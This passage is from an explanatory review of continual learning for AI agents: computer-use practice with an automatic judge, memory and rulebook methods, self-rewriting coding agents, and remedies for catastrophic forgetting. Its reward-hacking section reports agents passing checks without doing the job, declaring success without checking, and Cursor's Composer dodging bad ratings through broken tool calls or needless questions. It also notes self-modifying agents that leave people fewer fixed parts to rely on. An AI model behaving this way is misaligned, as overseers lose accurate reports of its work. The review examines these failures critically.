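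An automatic evaluator, CUAJudge, decides whether each practice attempt succeeded. It lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, compares the program's first and last states, and looks for evidence that the agent met each requirement. The agent trains on these pass-or-fail rewards for three rounds of 75 steps, with new tasks each round.

Xue and colleagues trained two agents on six programs, one program at a time. The figures are average success rates, in percent, over three runs of the benchmarks' own test tasks.

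| Program (number of test tasks) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Impress, slides (107) | 31.1 → 40.7 | 27.0 → 39.2 |
| Calc, spreadsheets (107) | 6.5 → 9.0 | 15.3 → 24.2 |
| Writer, documents (83) | 15.7 → 22.5 | 18.9 → 30.1 |
| Thunderbird, email (15) | 35.5 → 57.8 | 51.1 → 80.0 |
| KAlgebra, mathematics (31) | 10.8 → 28.0 | 9.7 → 26.9 |
| Celestia, astronomy (33) | 17.2 → 24.2 | 10.1 → 18.2 |

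These are the gains of 3 to 29 percentage points reported in the abstract. The largest, 29 points on Thunderbird, amounts to about four more tasks out of 15. The gains on slides and documents are smaller but were measured on many more tasks. Fixed rules scored nearly all of these tests, so the agents can't have improved just by learning to score well with CUAJudge.

UI-TARS scored higher on Impress when the tasks changed between rounds. It reached 40.7% with the full method and 36.4% when the new tasks were not based on its earlier results. When it kept practising the first set of tasks, its score fell from 34.2% after one round to 32.6% after three.

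The method also helped after changes to the software, such as a move from Ubuntu to Windows or a new version. Xue and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 145% on Calc, but both agents had succeeded in fewer than one in six Calc tasks even before the changes, so even a small absolute gain could be a large relative improvement.

To test for forgetting, the team ran each trained agent on all six programs. The average score always went up, by about 2 to 7 points, so practice on one program seems to teach habits that are useful in others. There were some small losses, such as Qwen's score on Calc, which fell from 15.3% to 11.8% after the agent trained on Thunderbird.

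They also trained agents on several programs in a row. Qwen learned five and finished with an average of 31.7%, up from 22.0%. It kept most of what it had learned about Impress, the slide program, scoring 37.3% at the end. UI-TARS's score on Impress rose from 31.1% to 40.7%, then fell to 33.9% after it had also trained on KAlgebra and Calc. Xue and colleagues say there was no catastrophic forgetting, which is fair for the averages, but UI-TARS lost about 70% of its gain on Impress after learning two more programs.

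The abstract's phrase "zero human data" also needs some qualification. People made the documents the agents looked through, and the method relies on GPT-5 to write tasks and GPT-5-mini to do part of the judging. When the open Qwen model wrote the tasks instead, an early score on Impress was only slightly lower, at 29.5% compared with 30.8%. UI-TARS follows instructions too poorly to write its own tasks.

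### How reliable is CUAJudge?

People who reviewed 288 practice attempts agreed with CUAJudge's verdicts 93.7% of the time, and confirmed 94.5% of the attempts it had marked as successful. In a test on 1,444 attempts by other agents, its verdicts matched those of rule-based checks 87.5% of the time.

A judge's agreement rate can be misleading when the agent usually fails. On attempts by OpenAI's o3 model, CUAJudge agreed with the rules 89.4% of the time, but only 42.1% of the attempts it accepted as successes were successes under the rules. We calculate from the published figures that o3 succeeded in about 9% of its attempts, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed with the rules about 91% of the time.

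The share of accepted successes that are real matters more for training, because each false success rewards the agent for a failure. This share was between 66% and 82% for the other three agents in the larger test. The human reviewers' figure of 94.5% is more relevant to ACuRL, since it comes from the agents and tasks used in training. However, the reviewers, like CUAJudge, saw only screenshots and a list of actions, so both could miss an error in a saved file that never appeared on the screen. Xue and colleagues found that some of the benchmark rules were also wrong, rejecting correct answers because of their format.

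### Learning from the step that went wrong

A pass-or-fail reward doesn't show where an attempt failed. Suppose the robot takes 20 actions to deliver a cup and makes one mistake, letting go before the cup is flat on the table. ACuRL gives every action in an attempt the same credit or blame, so the 19 good actions would become less likely too. Good actions also earn credit in successful deliveries, which offsets this blame, but only over many attempts.

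*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to find the step where an attempt went wrong. Its agent also practises on unfamiliar software, using tasks written by a language model that keeps a growing guidebook to each program. A second model, the World State Model, reads the whole record of an attempt and marks each action as useful or as leading to failure or a pointless loop.

Training then treats the two kinds of action differently:

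- For a useful action, the agent proposes several actions for the same screen. Each gets 1 point if it is the same type of action, such as a click, and up to 1 more for how closely it matches, for instance how near the click lands.
- For a harmful action, a separate term in the loss pushes the agent away from repeating it. This term has a weight of 0.2.

The success rate on five programs from the OSWorld benchmark rose from 11.3% to 34.5%. The best version first trained a specialist agent for each program, then trained one agent on the specialists' successful attempts and let it practise further. Training one agent on all five programs from the start reached 30.6%.

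Penalising the robot for letting go too early doesn't teach it when to let go, so it still needs successful deliveries to learn from. The method also depends on the judge correctly identifying the step that caused the failure. If the cup fell because of a poor grip ten steps earlier, penalising the release would teach the robot to hold on to cups. Xue and colleagues add that SEAgent trains on single steps, so it gets little practice at recovering from mistakes over several steps. In their comparison, ACuRL did better on Impress and Celestia, tied on Writer and was one point behind on KAlgebra.

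### Passing the check without doing the job

An agent learns to pass the check it is given, even if the check doesn't quite measure what people wanted. A robot rewarded for every upright cup could deliver empty cups, since they are easier to carry. If engineers added a scale to the tray, the robot could leave full cups upright on the floor. If they then added a camera over the bedside table, the robot could learn to avoid patients with cluttered tables. The robot need not intend to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward.

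Programs can pass tests in the same way. If the solver in Absolute Zero is given the examples that 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4, it could write a program that contains only those two answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore give it half of the examples and test its program on the rest. Their check on the proposer is less reliable. It runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, but a program that outputs the result of a coin toss will pass half the time.

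CUAJudge fails any attempt in which the agent makes a change the task didn't require, which is a useful guard against side effects. Its agreement with human reviewers stayed steady over three rounds, and Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents weren't exploiting the judge. That is encouraging, but three rounds is a short time, and longer training would give an agent more chances to find a weakness. About 30% of the finished agent's failures were cases where it declared success without checking the result, so an agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for a check.

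### Practice needs a task that can be repeated

These methods need outcomes that can be checked, and the agent must also be able to attempt the same task again from the same starting point. ACuRL runs 128 attempts per training step, each on its own virtual computer, and deletes the computers afterwards. Over 225 steps, that is 28,800 attempts for one program. If the hospital robot needed that many deliveries at 12 minutes each, they would take it 240 days of nonstop work.

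The robot could manage with fewer attempts if it started from a good policy, but somebody would still have to refill the cups, mop the floor and free it when it got stuck. A fair account of the robot's practice has to include this help. Suppose the robot makes 200 practice deliveries and the camera check records 170 successes, but a person straightened the cup or moved the robot in 40 of those successes. The robot's unaided success rate is 65%, not 85%. If engineers train on all 170 recordings unedited, they will also reward the actions that made the help necessary. It would be better to end each recording when a person steps in and count that attempt as a failure.

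The check is another weak point on a real robot, because it will often be a success detector, a network trained to judge from camera images whether a task succeeded. The detector is still an external check, since it doesn't rely on the robot's policy to assess its own work, but like CUAJudge it can count failures as successes. Engineers would need to compare its judgements regularly with what people find at the bedside, particularly after the robot's behaviour changes.

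The robot can't practise on patients. It can use a mannequin in an empty room to learn how to put down a cup without spilling it, and a bad attempt only spills some water. But it can't learn there how a confused patient will react when a machine reaches across the bed at night. Even if a sensor could score that encounter perfectly, no hospital could repeat it eight times from the same starting point to see which approach earned the most reward.

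## Learning through memory, rules and tools

The robot can't replay a meeting with a confused patient, but it can record what happened and consult the record before its next visit. This can change its behaviour while the weights stay fixed, because a language model's output depends on the text it receives as well as on its weights. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, describe such an agent with a formula that, using M for the model and mem for the memory as before, becomes

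a ~ π_M( · | x, Retrieve(mem, x))

The agent draws its action a from model M's probabilities, given the task x and any lessons retrieved from memory for that task. Adding a lesson to memory changes these probabilities without changing M.

Most of these methods use the same loop:

1. Record the episode, meaning everything the agent saw and did during one task.
2. Judge whether the task succeeded.
3. Have a language model distil the record into a short lesson.
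4. Store the lesson.
5. Before a later task, retrieve the most relevant lessons and add them to the model's input.

For the last step, an encoder usually converts each text into a vector, called an embedding. The search compares two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

### A lesson that misleads on another ward

Suppose the robot takes the morning tablets to ward 3, where many patients can't swallow them dry. A nurse sends it back for water, and the judge marks the episode as a failure. The model writes the lesson "Bring water with the morning tablets." The next morning the robot retrieves the lesson and brings both.

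The robot's next task is "take the morning tablets to ward 5", where some patients are waiting for operations and must not drink. In this simplified example, the embedding records only which words a text contains. The new task has seven words and shares six of them with "take the morning tablets to ward 3", so the similarity is 6/7, or 0.86. The memory also holds a note from an earlier task, "read the fasting list for ward 5", which also has seven words but shares only three with the new task, so its similarity is 0.43. If the robot retrieves only the best match, it gets the lesson about water but misses the one about fasting, and leaves a cup beside a patient who is about to have surgery.

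Real embeddings capture meaning much better than a count of shared words, but they would probably also rate the two deliveries as similar, because the tasks really are alike. The underlying problem is that the lesson leaves out the conditions under which it holds. The agent can't tell from one episode whether the nurse wanted water because of the ward, the patients' ages or the size of the tablets. A judge that checks only for a full, upright cup would even count the ward 5 delivery as a success, and the loop could then store a second lesson in favour of water.

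### Lessons without correct answers

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the loop without giving the agent any correct answers. A language model judges each attempt, and the memory stores lessons from both successes and failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. They compared the method with an agent that had no memory and with AWM, which stores routines from successful attempts only. The figures are percentage success rates on WebArena, excluding its map tasks.

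| Model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank also helped on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can repair real software faults. The share of faults repaired rose from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper emphasises gains on tasks that span several websites, but the percentages for those tasks are consistent with a set of 29, so each gain would amount to one or two tasks.

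Learning from failures as well as successes raised ReasoningBank's score on the shopping site from 46.5% to 49.7%. But AWM's score fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it stored failures, presumably because a failed routine is bad to copy without an explanation of why it failed.

The judge's verdicts on the shopping tasks were right only 72.7% of the time. To test the effect of such errors, the team simulated judges of different quality by randomly flipping some of the true verdicts. Success rates were similar for judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and best for a perfect one. This is encouraging, but random mistakes are the easiest to tolerate because they don't consistently favour the same wrong conclusion. A judge that approves every upright cup makes the same mistake every time, and the memory would fill up with lessons based on that mistake.

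*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called ACE with and without access to correct answers. ACE keeps a "playbook" of short entries, each with counters for how often it helped or did harm. One model attempts the task, a second extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new entries. An ordinary program merges these into the playbook.

That last step avoids a failure the team calls context collapse. An earlier method had the model rewrite its whole memory after each task. The memory grew to 18,282 tokens and accuracy reached 66.7%, but the next rewrite shrank the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no memory.

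In the table, "in advance" means that ACE built the playbook from separate training tasks, and "during use" means that it added to the playbook after each test task. AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, which the agent operates by writing code. In FiNER, the model identifies which of 139 types an item in a financial report belongs to, and in Formula it does financial calculations. All scores are percentages and were obtained with the model DeepSeek-V3.1.

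| Playbook | Correct answers? | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| In advance | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| In advance | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| During use | Yes | not reported | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| During use | No | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

On AppWorld, having the correct answers made little difference. The agent's code either runs or produces an error, so every attempt gets an external check. The paper's main AppWorld result for learning during use is 59.5%, but that agent started with a playbook built in advance. On FiNER, the model gets no error when it picks the wrong type for an item, and learning during use lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading signals can pollute the playbook when feedback is unreliable.

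The 8.6% gain on finance reported in the abstract is an average lead over rival methods, and more than half of it comes from runs in which ACE had the correct answers.

People can read a written memory, unlike a network's weights. A hospital that finds the lesson about water can delete it or add the missing condition, but nobody knows how to remove a single lesson from weights so cleanly. This only helps if somebody reads the memory. A follow-up, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also lets the agent revise its method for writing the playbook. The system reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

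### Memory compared with weight training

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, built a benchmark that compares several ways of learning from experience. An agent plays the same text adventure several times in a row, typing commands such as "go west", and the game resets to the same starting point each time. There are six games. The game awards points, so the agent has a reward but no labels. If R(e) is the score in episode e, K is the number of episodes and R_max is the highest possible score, the result is

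AUC = Σₑ R(e) / (K · R_max)

An agent that scores 10, 30 and 50 out of 100 in three episodes gets 90/300, or 0.30. The measure rewards fast learning as well as a good final score.

The team's own method, EvoTest, goes beyond adding notes. After each episode, a second model reads the transcript and proposes new versions of the agent. It can rewrite the agent's instructions, record which actions earned points, change settings such as how random the choices are, and edit the small programs that search the memory and summarise progress. EvoTest then picks the version with the highest value of

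μ + β · √(ln N / (1 + n))

where μ is the version's average score so far, n is how often the agent has used it, N is the total number of episodes and β sets the taste for experiment. The second term favours versions with few trials. If a new version does badly, its average drops and a more reliable one can replace it. Without this rule, EvoTest's result on the game Detective fell from 0.94 to 0.68, because the agent would commit to a version that had been lucky once.

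These are the average results over the six games:

| What the agent keeps between episodes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| Full transcripts of earlier episodes | 0.13 |
| A running summary | 0.25 |
| Written reflections on its mistakes (Reflexion) | 0.32 |
| Improved instructions (EvoPrompt) | 0.34 |
| Weights trained to imitate its own actions | 0.23 |
| Weights trained by reinforcement learning | 0.30 |
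| EvoTest | 0.47 |

Raw memory helped very little here, and most of the benefit came from interpreting the record. The Detective result fell to 0.52 without the rewriting of instructions, but only to 0.82 without the memory.

EvoTest's reported 57% improvement over reinforcement learning comes from a comparison that is unfair to weight training. The two weight-training agents used the open model Qwen3-32B, while the other agents in the table used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and EvoTest also used OpenAI's o3 to revise the agent. The paper includes a fairer comparison on three of the games, with Qwen3-32B in every role. EvoTest scored 0.35 and reinforcement learning 0.31, a lead of about 13%. Replacing only the reviser with o3 raised EvoTest's score to 0.40.

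EvoTest took 20 to 30 seconds to update, while weight training took 5 to 10 minutes on four expensive processors. But the games it was tested on suit memory unusually well. An action that earned points in a room will earn them there again, because the game resets exactly, unlike a hospital ward. Even with this advantage, EvoTest scored only 0.14 on Zork1.

MetaClaw combines both kinds of learning in a software assistant. After failures, a language model writes new rules, such as "create a backup before changing a file", which take effect at once. Weight updates come later, when the user is away. The system treats the user as away during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's calendar. A network that scores the agent's steps provides the reward for these updates.

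MetaClaw has to keep outdated attempts out of its training data. Suppose the assistant fails to make a backup on Monday and gains the rule about backups on Tuesday. If Wednesday's training includes Monday's attempt, it will adjust the weights to fix a mistake that the rule has already fixed. MetaClaw therefore gives each attempt a version number and discards those older than the latest rules.

Xia and colleagues tested it on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. Part I has 30 days and 346 questions, which get harder over time. Part II has 14 days and 588 questions and depends more on following house rules, such as how to write dates. Some questions are multiple choice, and others ask for a file that has to pass every automatic check. Each question in Part I comes with the result of the previous one, so the assistant gets some outside feedback as it learns.

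| Model and method | Part I accuracy | Part I files completed | Part II accuracy | Part II files completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, unchanged | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, rules | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, unchanged | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, rules and weight updates | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

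Rules alone helped both models, but they didn't help Kimi-K2.5 finish more files in Part I. In one example, it had to add a four-field record to a log. The rules gave it the right date format, but it left out a field until after the weight updates. Knowing a rule and carrying out a long job reliably seem to be separate problems. The experiment has no run with weight updates alone, so it can't show how much the rules contributed to the combined result.

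In Part I, accuracy was often above 50% during the first ten days and mostly below 30% by the last six. The unchanged models also declined as the questions got harder, so the drop isn't evidence that the memory wore out. However, the accumulated rules stopped giving much of an advantage on the hardest tasks. In Part II, the share of files that Kimi-K2.5 completed with the full method rose from about 9% in the first four days to 100% on days 12 and 14. Each of those days has only about 11 file tasks, and the team wrote all the questions, so the size of the gains may not carry over to real offices.

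### Agents that rewrite their tools and code

The robot could also turn its experience into a program, such as one that checks the lift controller for queues. Programs are less ambiguous than written advice, and engineers can test them before the robot uses them.

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are out of reach for practical systems. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never change, and repeats these steps:

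1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have it read the logs of its own test results and propose an improvement.
3. Have it edit its own code to make that improvement.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tested SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had built itself a more precise editing tool and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among them. Keeping weaker agents helped, because the best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents.

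Picking the best of many agents by their test scores overstates how good the winner is, so its results on other tasks and models are more convincing. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original code. These results all relied on tests that people had written, and a single run took about two weeks.

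Later systems change other parts of the design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the procedure that manages its archive and chooses parents, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that makes the self-modification procedure editable too. This gives the agent more ways to improve but leaves people fewer fixed parts to rely on.

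### Whether an agent needs new weights

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved within a few years. In August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports these statements and the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that simply scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

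In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the case for leaving a model's weights unchanged. A model's context window, the text it can take in at once, keeps growing. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could hold a record of those six months in its context and consult it.

Patel doubts this for several reasons. The stored context would grow with every user and every month, and models tend to get worse with very long inputs. He thinks people learn by compressing experience, which helps them generalise. He also estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and the model currently learns nothing from this.

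His objection to ever-growing transcripts is strong, and the EvoTest result for full transcripts supports it. But ReasoningBank and ACE compress experience into lessons instead of keeping everything, so compression doesn't require new weights. The better argument for changing weights is that some skills are hard to write down. The robot can learn from a note to bring water with the tablets on ward 3, but it probably can't learn from one how to hold an unfamiliar cup. MetaClaw's results fit this distinction, since weight updates helped most where the model had the rule and still failed to do the job. Unlike adding a note, though, training can overwrite older skills.

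Most products that seem to learn from their users do so through memory. Transformer gives the example of Claude, which stores information from chats in a separate database while its weights stay frozen. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes routine weight updates as a problem of trust as well as tooling, because a company would need good answers on privacy, deliberate data poisoning and how to undo a bad update. Gradient Flow guesses that these updates will appear first in busy services with clear feedback.

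Composer, the coding model from the software company Cursor, fits that description and does update its weights from use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and trains a new version as often as every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates Cursor's account to March 2026, the signals are whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied reply. Each new version must pass tests before release.

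The gains were small. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, edits survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to avoid bad ratings without doing better work, such as by making broken tool calls or asking unnecessary questions to delay an edit.

Composer shows that a company can run this kind of learning in a commercial product, but its updates pool the reactions of a great many programmers. A robot learning one hospital's habits might make a few dozen deliveries a day on a ward, which is enough to write a useful note but very little to train a network on.

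## Keeping old skills while learning new ones

Training a model on a new task can damage its existing skills, because they depend on many of the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The gradient for the new task measures how each weight affects the loss on that task, without accounting for performance on old ones.

Suppose one small part of the hospital robot's network decides how many centimetres to leave when the robot passes something:

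gap = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

The input x₁ is 1 for every obstacle, and x₂ is 1 only for a parked trolley. The old hospital had no parked trolleys, and the robot learned there to pass wheelchairs at 60 cm, so w₁ = 60 and w₂ = 0. In the new hospital's narrow corridors, successful trips teach it that 20 cm is right for a trolley. The loss for trolleys is

L_new = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 20)²

The derivative of the loss is the same for both weights, w₁ + w₂ − 20, and starts at 40. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers each weight by 4, and training ends at w₁ = 40 and w₂ = −20. The trolley gap is now correct, but the robot also passes wheelchairs at 40 cm, although no wheelchair appeared in the training. Weights of 60 and −40 would have suited both obstacles, but the loss is no lower for them than for 40 and −20.

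Large pretrained models usually lose only part of their old knowledge, and how much they lose depends heavily on the training method. Transformer, by contrast, describes the loss as sudden and complete.

### When a network stops learning

A network can also fail in the opposite way, called loss of plasticity, in which it gets worse at learning anything new after training for a long time. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gave the best-known demonstration. The researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to train networks to tell apart one pair of classes after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. The pairs stay equally hard on average, so a falling score means that the networks are learning less well. On early pairs, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly,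 but by the 2,000th pair they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

The team also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. With the floor's friction held constant, performance under a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

Two changes inside the network probably contribute to plasticity loss. Many units go dormant, outputting zero for almost every input, and training can hardly revive a unit that has almost no effect on the output. The weights also tend to grow, which makes a step of the same size smaller relative to the weight. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links plasticity loss to this effect and proposes raising the learning rate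 again. *FIRE* (2026) lists dormant units and growing weights among the known warning signs, and engineers can measure both without labels.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives new random weights to a tiny share of the least-used units at each step. They conclude that lasting plasticity requires some randomness, but their own results are less clear-cut. A plain penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, kept a network improving over at least 5,000 pairs of classes.

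In 2024, researchers considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) have since tested small ones in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* The models had 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting word embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. All the models eventually learned more slowly. The two smallest slowed after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights slowed only after the seventh, when it had read 280 billion tokens. Larger models kept their learning speed for longer, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before it slowed.

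A robot on one ward won't soon collect the equivalent of 280 billion tokens, but at ten commands a second it would reach the ant's 3 million steps in three and a half days. The danger therefore depends a lot on the kind of training. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that the problem is smaller when tasks change gradually, as they often do on a ward. Gradual change can't be complete protection, though, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw plasticity loss with a constant mixture of languages.

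### Replaying old data

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to mix old data into the new training data. In the corridor example, adding wheelchair trips adds ½(w₁ − 60)² to the loss. The total loss is then zero only when the weights are 60 and −40.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. A low learning rate also helps but requires many more training steps. With replay, engineers can train quickly and the model forgets little.

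Robots probably need something similar. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tests robot policies built on large pretrained networks. Despite the title, pretraining alone did not prevent forgetting. When two of these policies learned LIBERO tasks one after another without replay, they scored between 0.56 and 0.76 on a measure of forgetting, where zero means no forgetting.

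Replay requires the old data, here recordings of patients. The first hospital might not allow those recordings to leave the building, and the robot's maker may have no right to keep them. A language model can partly avoid this problem by writing its own replacement data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture of the model's published training data and answers that the unmodified model wrote. But the robot's policy outputs movements, not camera images, so it would need a good world model to recreate an encounter with a wheelchair. Generated data also repeats the original model's mistakes.

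### Protecting the important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted to avoid storing data for every task. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, stores how much each weight mattered and makes important weights harder to move:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, estimated by averaging the squared derivative of the log-probability of the old data with respect to that weight. The penalty pulls each weight back toward θᵢ* like a spring, which is stiffer where Fᵢ is larger.

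For wheelchairs x₂ is always 0, so w₂ has no effect and F₂ = 0. If F₁ = 1, the total loss is lowest at w₁ = 60 and w₂ = −40. If F₁ and F₂ were both 1, with λ = 2, training would end at w₁ = 50 and w₂ = −10. The robot would then pass wheelchairs at 50 cm and trolleys at 40 cm, which is wrong for both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a network on several versions of a digit-recognition task. Equal penalties slowed the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the next version properly.

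The researchers also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn. Each game played at human level scored 1, for a maximum total of 10. Agents trained with the penalty learned to play several games, while those trained without it stayed below a total of 1.

The computer needs old data only once, to estimate F. According to *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 samples were enough for a set of small photographs. The robot's maker could therefore estimate F before delivery and ship the robot without the patient recordings. But the method also requires detecting when one task ends and the next begins. The Atari agents used a separate model to recognise the game, and changes on a ward are far less clear than a switch between games.

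### Adding small modules

Engineers can also freeze the original weights and train a small addition. The most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a thin side of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. As with SOLO's add-on, engineers can undo everything by switching the module off.

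A module can still disturb old skills while it is on. If the robot's module lowers both w₁ and w₂ by 20, the robot passes wheelchairs at 40 cm, just as before. The agent must therefore know when to use each module, which is easy with one module per hospital but much harder with one per kind of obstacle. A module that keeps learning can also overwrite what it learned earlier. Transformer adds that LoRA suits small updates and can't handle large changes of skill.

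### Learning from the model's own outputs

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate answers supplied by someone else. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, using correct answers from a larger model for SFT and a program that marked each attempt for reinforcement learning. It measured the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, including two safety tests, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

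| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

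Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in all six cases, and each method gave better results on the new task in three of them. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the current model's outputs. When Chen and colleagues collected the model's own correct answers once, at the start, and used them for SFT, the model still forgot a lot. Collecting new answers before each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

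Suppose a robot can take two equally good routes to a ward. It takes the east route in 60% of attempts, the west route in 20%, and a wrong turn in the remaining 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both good routes equally, so they keep their three-to-one ratio and end near 75% and 25%. If a person's demonstrations all happen to use the west route, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes the robot towards 100% west, a much larger change than the task requires.

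Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), both on three language tasks and with a simulated robot arm. The arm learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers, which it could already do. They argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs on the new task move from the original ones, measured by KL divergence. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. When they chose SFT labels that kept the image network as close as possible to the original, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

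The distance is probably only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues found cases that it didn't fit, and so did *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026). In the latter, reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. Reinforcement learning's advantage is well supported for models of up to about 8 billion weights, but these experiments relied on correct answers to compute the reward.

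In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) replace the reward with a demonstration. One copy of the model, the student, is given only the task and writes an answer. Another copy, the teacher, is given the task and a demonstration. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token of its own answer towards the teacher's.

On science questions, SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.1% to 66.2%, but its average on six tests of earlier skills fell from 65.5% to 53.4%. Self-distillation raised the science score to 70.2% and kept the average on those six tests at 64.5%. It took about four times as long as SFT, and it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model learned too little from seeing a demonstration. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that self-distillation trains the student to match the teacher completely,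 and proposes limiting how closely the student has to match. Both versions need someone to supply demonstrations, which a robot working alone doesn't have.

### ESRL and learning from votes

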